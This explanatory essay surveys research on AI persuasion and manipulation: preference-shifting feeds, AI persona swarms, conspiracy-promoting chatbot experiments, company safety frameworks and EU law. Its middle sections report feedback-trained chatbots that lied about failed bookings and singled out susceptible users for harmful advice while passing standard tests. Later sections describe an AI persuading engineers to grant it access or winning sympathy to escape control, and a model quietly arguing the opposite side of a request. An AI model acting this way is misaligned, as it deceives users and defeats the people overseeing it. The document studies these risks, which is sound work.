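Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait gets the next click but lowers people's trust in the feed, so a system that plans only for the next click will choose it even when one that plans further ahead might not. Serving the preferences a person started with isn't enough either. If Bob had begun as a conspiracy theorist and later had doubts, a system that served his starting preferences would push him back toward conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found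 that each could either reward unwanted influence or make a system so cautious that it often did nothing.

The proof covers anything that alters how a person rates what they see, including beliefs and moods. Bob, for example, may have wanted the truth all along and merely acquired false beliefs about where to find it. The theory explains why a system might gain from changing people, but it doesn't predict that the system would change their preferences rather than their beliefs.

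### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbot companies can train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this could teach a model. They repeatedly retrained a small model that already had safety training on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

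In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. It learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared after only a few rounds of retraining.

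The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and give them harmful advice, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before, presumably because the tests contained nothing resembling these users.

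Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking chatbot switched from lying to more subtly steering people away from booking.

The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour by design, and nobody knows how many real users would. Most of the training also covered exchanges of only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbots did not become significantly more harmful. The experiments are therefore better evidence that chatbots can learn to exploit people who are already susceptible than that they can learn to change someone's preferences over months. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected AI systems to become more persuasive as they formed lasting relationships with users, but this remains largely untested.

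### Crowds of AI personas

People also form opinions by watching what others around them seem to think. In the essay *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated one message, which made them easier to detect. The new personas could have different styles and interests but agree on the subject the operator cares about, so readers would see what looked like a broad consensus.

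A false consensus is misleading because people treat each voice as separate evidence. Take a reader who is undecided about a claim and thinks that any given commenter is right 60% of the time. If ten independent commenters say the claim is true, the reader should put the odds at:

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

But if one operator runs all ten accounts and would have posted the same thing whether or not it was true, their agreement is no evidence that it is true, and the odds should stay even.

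The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI writes usable propaganda cheaply | Good: a Russian site more than doubled its output with no detectable loss of persuasiveness |
| AI personas can take part in a real community | Some: accounts in the Reddit experiment posted for months before the researchers told the moderators |
| Many personas coordinate and adapt with little human help | Demonstrations of the components, but no clear case in a real campaign |
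| People mistake the personas for majority opinion | Plausible, but no direct test with coordinated AI personas |
| The false majority changes what people believe, want or do | Mixed evidence on norms in general, and none on AI personas |

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and credibility while AI supplies volume and translation. The original essay presents the harms as "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

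The personas would also need an audience. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome the limits on cost and speed that held back human-run operations such as Russia's in 2016. But that operation mostly reached strong Republicans, and posting more often would not necessarily have reached other people. Personas seem more likely to reach them by joining communities they already use.

A false consensus could also affect people who never see it online. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits the personas' direct reach. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that journalists and officials may mistake what they see online for national opinion, and that radio talk shows can then pass it on.

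Personas might have the most power over people who will act only if they expect others to. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, gives the example of convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. If enough generals believe this, the claim becomes true. The generals could act differently without wanting anything new, like the men who attacked their neighbours only once they expected others to join in.

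### One assistant or many

The owner of a popular assistant doesn't need to invent a crowd, because a slant in its answers pushes all its users in the same direction. With many assistants, the slants partly cancel out. In a simple model where *n* assistants have equal numbers of users, the typical net effect on the population is:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Here *s* is the typical effect of one assistant's slant on its own users, and ρ is the correlation between different assistants' slants. If *s* is one percentage point of the vote, a single assistant typically moves the electorate by one point, while a hundred assistants with unrelated slants (ρ = 0) typically move it by only 0.1 points. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred assistants still move it by about 0.7 points, so having more companies doesn't reduce the effect much if their products lean the same way.

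Different companies' AI assistants might lean the same way because they learn from similar text. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that collects training data for language models. If this works, one operation could slant several companies' assistants without the companies' knowledge. The assistants might also lean the same way because the companies share some interests, such as avoiding costly regulation of AI.

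Opposite slants cancel out only if the rivals have similar skill and reach and the same people hear both. If conservatives use one assistant and liberals another, the average opinion may not move while the two groups drift apart, as in the simulation of cable news viewers. Schroeder and colleagues also doubt that well-meaning personas could cancel out malicious ones, because outrage tends to spread further than civil argument and because honest groups won't use deception.

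People may resist persuasion less when it comes from an AI assistant than when it comes from another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many apparently saw no point in arguing with something that couldn't change its mind. A rival assistant would have the same advantage, so the effect matters most when people rely on only one assistant. The result may not hold for subjects people feel strongly about.

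Whoever controls a dominant assistant would have this influence even if the AI had no aims of its own. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) argues that a small group controlling superhuman AI could seize a country in much the same way as a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend), and considers the two risks comparably important. Persuasion could help either the group or the AI win over people whose cooperation it needed, or discourage others from resisting.

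### Persuasion as a route to AI takeover

An AI system seeking power might need human help to get it. Tadepalli describes the worry that an AI could convince people to act for it before it can act in the world on its own. For example, it might persuade an engineer to give it access to a restricted system.

In an essay that Forethought published in December 2026, Linch argues more broadly that AI systems are already within the human range at persuasion and could exceed the best humans in the near future. Linch argues that superhuman persuasion would matter in many of the earliest and most likely routes to AI takeover. "Superhuman" here means clearly better than, say, Bill Clinton at politics, not capable of hypnosis or arguments nobody can resist.

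The least certain premise is that superhuman persuasion will arrive soon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. So far, AI has improved faster at mathematics and programming than at persuasion, and its lead over the debaters tested by Hackenburg and colleagues depended on writing more and faster. Linch also notes that industries built on persuasion don't seem to have adopted language models faster than other office-based industries, although one would expect them to if the models were already as good as professionals. Recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has made Linch think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated research.

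Linch also argues that superhuman persuasion could do catastrophic harm without a takeover. It could spread false beliefs that make people worse at handling the arrival of more powerful AI, or entrench preferences that people would have rejected after better reflection. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob illustrates how preferences could become entrenched. A developer might regularly retrain a system on what people currently want, but once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy content.

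*Persuasion Tools*, an earlier and openly speculative essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises the possibility that taking arguments at face value would be a security risk if persuasive tools became powerful. People might then ignore the arguments and consider only whether they trust the speaker. That would protect them from manipulation, but it would also make it harder for good arguments to correct their mistakes.

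*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really benefits them and show them why, which requires no trickery. Lyndon Johnson gained power in the US Senate partly by learning what each senator wanted and arranging swaps of committee seats, votes and favours. These deals benefited the senators and gave him influence over people who often disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more deals, take a share of the gains and use that share to arrange more.

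Each deal can be good for the person who accepts it but bad for people as a whole. Suppose a million people each get an offer worth £100, and every accepted offer gives the AI a little more power, which costs each of the million people a tenth of a penny. Someone who refuses gives up £100 to save a tenth of a penny. But if everyone accepts, each person gains £100 and loses £1,000, because they lose a tenth of a penny for each of the million deals.

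Binder thinks competing AI systems might limit this by offering better terms, but a small early advantage could also grow until one system dominated. This could happen without changing anyone's preferences, so studies that measure changes in opinion would not detect it. But the AI would need permission to make deals and something to offer, and companies and governments can restrict both.

Another objection to all these scenarios is that people must first listen to the system and trust it, which Simon expects to limit AI's persuasive power for the foreseeable future. The objection is strong for elections, where Velez and colleagues think experiments probably overstate the risk. It is weaker for a takeover attempt, which might require persuading only a few engineers or officials who already work with the system every day. People would also willingly listen to deals that benefit them. Still,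 the engineers or officials would have to get past colleagues and security rules, and persuading someone to break a rule is harder than changing a survey answer.

One commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that developers would let AI systems speak freely on the biggest questions, such as whether they are misaligned. Such limits could reduce the danger from the AI, but they would give developers more control over what everyone else hears.

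### What a loss of empathy would add

Nobody has tested whether any of these mechanisms would reduce empathy, or what would follow if they did, so the links described here are conjecture.

Reducing users' concern for others would increase engagement with a feed only if less concerned users clicked more, and it is at least as plausible that more concerned users do. In the Dutch survey, the more empathic voters disliked opposing parties more, so they might also react more to hostile posts. A feed that maximises engagement might therefore widen the gap between concern for insiders and concern for outsiders without lowering empathy overall. A chatbot that always took the user's side in a quarrel could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

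AI personas could make cruelty look normal without changing how anyone feels. For example, if everyone on a town's forum seems to want the refugees gone, a woman who pities them may keep quiet. She might speak up once she learns that the accounts were fake. But if she had stopped caring about them by then, exposing the accounts would come too late.

A dominant AI assistant could reduce concern for a group without saying anything false. In a war, for instance, it could name one side's dead and give only a total for the other side's. Officials and soldiers might then be less likely to resist a government that wanted to harm that group, although fear and self-interest could also keep them obedient.

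The deals Binder describes might also become more dangerous. A trade can benefit both parties but hurt a third person, and concern for that person is one reason people refuse. If people cared less about outsiders, an AI would find more of these harmful trades that both parties would accept.

A loss of concern could also be hard to reverse, because an assistant that served people's current preferences would have no reason to restore a concern they had lost and did not miss.

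However, an AI that wanted power might do better by increasing empathy, at least towards itself. Someone who believed that an AI system was suffering might help it escape human control out of compassion.

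## Tests of safeguards, and the rules made for persuasive AI

Most experiments on AI persuasion don't restrict what the chatbot can say. Developers can train or instruct a chatbot not to mislead people, and people who have heard something false can be given a correction later. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such safeguards in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

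### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. These people exchanged messages with a chatbot that had been instructed to argue either for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes, and then rated the theory again. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

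In three of the experiments, the instructions also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. This version raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and found similar effects, an increase of 11.9 points and a decrease of 12.9. The ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safety training did little to prevent this.

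On average, then, the truth had no advantage, though it may have had one in producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading chatbot persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while the honest one persuaded fewer people but got them to abandon the theory more fully.

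The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
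| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in 15.6%. A developer can evidently build a capable model that usually won't promote conspiracy theories. But its behavior protects only the people who use that model, and a propagandist could choose one of the other three models.

These results apply to people who already found a theory half-plausible. Firm believers and firm sceptics would probably change their beliefs less. The experiments also lacked a control group that heard no argument, although earlier studies of this kind found that a neutral chat barely changes belief.

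### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for a theory fell from 23% to 6%. That case raised belief by about 4.5 points instead of 11.9, while its case against a theory lowered belief by about as much as before (11.0 points).

Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't do as it was told. In 14.8% of cases it failed to promote the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be about 4.5, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest:

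(0.852 × 7.8) − (0.148 × 14.4) ≈ 4.5

So when the chatbot did argue its assigned side, it kept roughly two-thirds of its earlier effect despite the instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which it changed sides, but by this calculation weaker arguments account for roughly half of the improvement. The comparison uses separately recruited groups, and the researchers did not register a plan for this experiment in advance.

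A chatbot can mislead people with accurate claims by choosing which ones to mention. Suppose someone suspects that officials covered up a chemical spill. The chatbot could truthfully report that the officials took three days to make a statement and that a laboratory lost some samples. It could leave out that the three days were a public holiday and that the lost samples came from another town. A monitor that checked each claim separately would find nothing wrong.

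This worry seems to hold in practice. In each of their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Even in these, the chatbots that promoted theories raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

An accuracy instruction also works only if whoever runs the chatbot chooses to include it. A company could add one to its own assistant, but someone running a downloadable model for an influence operation could leave it out.

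### Corrections, labels and warnings

After each misleading conversation, the researchers told the participant that the AI might have used false information. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, then rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction was close to ideal, because outside an experiment fact-checkers usually can't see a private conversation or reply to it within minutes.

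People also seemed more reluctant to spread a theory than to believe it. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against a theory, the proportion of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After arguments in favour, it rose by at most 8.8 points, an increase that could be due to chance. If people behave this way on real platforms, a misleading chatbot may have less influence on its users' friends than on the users themselves.

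The most useful survey of corrections in general is Courchesne, Ilhardt and Shapiro's *Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures* (2021). It covers 223 studies, 133 of which reported that telling people about false information, or labelling it, reduced false beliefs. Changing a belief did not necessarily change a preference, however. In two of the studies it cites, correcting a politician's false claims made people believe the claims less but did not reduce support for the politician.

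The research had concentrated on fact-checking, a small part of what platforms do. Only four of the studies directly tested a countermeasure on people's real use of social media. None tested removing accounts or looked at measures aimed at the people who run influence operations. *Measuring the Efficacy of Influence Operations Countermeasures* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) also lists sanctions, limits on microtargeting and changes to recommendation software among the policies with almost no good evidence behind them.

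Meta's election trials have since filled part of this gap, with discouraging results. For example, removing reshared posts from people's feeds had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions. Account removals are still hard to judge, because a list of closed accounts in a takedown report can't show what people would have believed if those accounts had stayed open.

Warnings can do harm if vague or exaggerated. Courchesne and colleagues describe an experiment in which warnings about doctored videos made people disbelieve the accompanying videos, whether fake or real. In a field experiment on Twitter, users shared more low-quality and partisan content after another account corrected them.

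Labelling AI output looks like a weak defence against persuasion. Neither labels nor warnings made a significant difference in the e-book experiment. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form said that its information might be inaccurate. The chatbots still moved their views by more than ten points, though the experiments had no unwarned group, so we can't tell how much the warning helped. Disclosure might backfire on some subjects, since Tomaino's participants argued less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Labels still have a purpose, because people are entitled to know whether they are dealing with a person.

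Another approach is to teach people how misleading arguments work, such as those that rely on fake experts, before they encounter them, sometimes through a game. Courchesne and colleagues found early evidence that this "inoculation" can reduce the sharing of misinformation. It seems less promising against a chatbot that leaves facts out, because readers usually need to know a fact already to notice that it's missing.

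### Company rules

AI companies also publish frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, most of which dates from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, along with hacking, weapons of mass destruction and the model's ability to act autonomously.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. OpenAI now tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because influence on a population tends to build up slowly and people can counter it. But slow harm can also be hard to undo, as with Bob, who asks for more conspiracy theories once he believes them.

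OpenAI now relies on restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations that lead to bans (as with Russian accounts in August 2026), and its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. These measures may prevent some abuse. But while a model that reaches a high level in a tracked category must have adequate safeguards before release, no level of persuasive ability triggers that requirement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also says that the models people use do not yet fully follow it, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it partly a target.

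Some outsiders objected to the change. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that persuasion did not even become a "research category", the lower tier for risks that OpenAI is still studying. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules.

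The framework may change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began a rewrite in August 2026 for reasons that concerned hacking, not persuasion. OpenAI had paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the critical level for hacking, which shows that tracking a risk can lead to a pause in development. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 framework.

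Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, and the threshold remains in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. The company would then need a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. It calls the threshold "exploratory" and recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation does harm more slowly than some other threats.

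The threshold concerns misuse, chiefly by outsiders, and the release safeguards apply only to models that people outside the company can use. The threshold is therefore poorly suited to two of the more worrying possibilities, that a company slants its own assistant or that a model persuades the company's engineers to give it more access. Google DeepMind covers misaligned models in a separate part of the framework, but that part applies when a model can understand its situation and evade oversight, not when it can persuade people. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, also criticises the company for remaining the main judge of its own models.

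### How companies and laboratories test for manipulation

Google DeepMind's tests are more thorough than a typical persuasion experiment. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and was instructed either to use particular manipulative tactics or not to deceive them. A comparison group read one-sided information cards, so the experiments measured what a conversation added to biased information. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, including by committing money.

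The model changed both beliefs and behaviour. It used manipulative tactics most when told to, but using them more often did not consistently make it more successful. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that the model was least effective on health. Results also differed between countries, so a model that does little harm in a British test might do more in India.

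These tests improve on most studies by recording actions as well as opinions. But they count people whom the model convinced honestly among its successes, and participants had agreed to have the conversation. King acknowledges that the results may not predict behaviour outside the laboratory. A model could pass because people resisted it for a few minutes, or fail even though hardly anyone would choose to talk to it.

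The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes a simpler test, with a "yellow line", or early warning, at a persuasion success rate of 60%. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed it in an experiment on people. An update of the report (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts any movement in the intended direction as a success, which makes the rate hard to interpret. A chatbot that moved 61% of people by one point would cross the line, but one that moved 50% by 40 points would not.

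Liu and colleagues also had ten newer models try to persuade other AI models, and the newer models succeeded in 82% to 99% of attempts to reverse an opinion. These results are weak evidence of how well they would persuade people. In the 2025 tests, AI models changed their opinions 76% of the time, compared with 51% for humans, and the laboratory warned against using them as stand-ins for people. The update describes training that reduced how far two small models shifted their opinions under persuasion, by 62% and 49%. That training could help protect AI agents from manipulation, but not the people who talk to them.

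The laboratory also has a "red line" for severe or autonomous mass manipulation, but it concedes that a test of one short session can't show whether a model has crossed it. Most tests of AI persuasion, including the conspiracy experiments, have the same limitation.

### The law in the European Union

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban has applied since February 2025. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban covers such techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm".

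The Act also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, which they can show they meet by following the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google and OpenAI have signed it. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess manipulation, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

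Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers could matter most for a slanted assistant, because an inspector might find the instructions that caused a one-point effect on votes, which outsiders would need an enormous experiment to detect.

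The requirement of significant harm could let some large-scale influence escape the ban. If an assistant moved the average vote of 100 million people by one point, it might change the result of an election, but it would be hard to name anyone it had seriously harmed. Akbulut and colleagues raise the same concern about small harms that add up across a society. The ban could in principle cover the selective use of true statements, but a regulator would have to show that a set of accurate answers amounted to manipulation. European law is also hard to enforce against an anonymous operator abroad who runs a downloadable model.

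### Harm to people outside the conversation

None of these tests would reliably detect a loss of empathy. The conspiracy experiments measured beliefs, the Shanghai tests measured opinions, and most of the countermeasure studies measured beliefs, knowledge or intentions. Fact-checkers would have nothing to correct if an assistant made people indifferent to a minority by reporting only true stories about crime.

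The definition of harm can also leave out harm to other people. Akbulut and colleagues judge whether a change in belief or behaviour is harmful by whether it goes against the interests of the person who changed. Someone who stops caring about refugees may lose nothing, even though the refugees lose a great deal. The EU ban also covers significant harm to other people, but a regulator would still need evidence that the AI had caused it.

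Google DeepMind could fairly easily adapt its tests to measure compassion. Its participants already make decisions about money, so one decision could be how much to share with a member of the group under discussion. The ethical problem is harder, because researchers shouldn't try to make thousands of people less compassionate. They could instead check whether a model will write material meant to do that, or measure how well it increases compassion as a rough guide to how well it could reduce it.

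### The free-speech objection

Rules against persuasive AI could also suppress legitimate argument. A chatbot that can talk people into a conspiracy theory can usually talk them out of one, so limiting its ability to persuade would weaken good arguments along with bad ones. Someone would also have to decide what counts as misleading. The theories in the conspiracy experiments included the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which many people once dismissed and serious investigators now treat as possible. A government could call its critics manipulative, and a company could say the same of people who want to regulate it.

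OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to both "intellectual freedom" and guardrails. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows how these aims can conflict. In the experiment, the researchers instructing the model wanted it to mislead people, so it did some good by arguing the other way. But a student preparing for a debate might also ask for the best case for a theory. If the model argued against the theory without saying it had declined the request, the student would have less control than if it had openly refused.

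One reply is that rules can restrict deception without restricting opinions. A ban on invented evidence and false identities applies equally to every side, and the accuracy instruction did little to weaken the honest case against conspiracy theories. Another reply is that limits on a company's product leave people free to make the same argument themselves. That second reply is less convincing now that so many people use chatbots to find information and write.

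A stronger reply is that having no rules would not make a popular assistant neutral, because its owner already decides how it answers. After Grok's remarks about South Africa, xAI published the assistant's instructions. Requiring owners to do this would expose some slants without anyone having to decide which opinions are true, but it would miss slants that came from training.

The free-speech objection is therefore strong against caps on persuasive ability and lists of forbidden views, but fairly weak against rules on disclosure, impersonation and invented evidence. Unfortunately, a chatbot can comply with those narrower rules and still mislead people by selecting which accurate facts to present. A rule against this would require someone to decide which omissions are misleading, and every newspaper editor and campaigner leaves things out.
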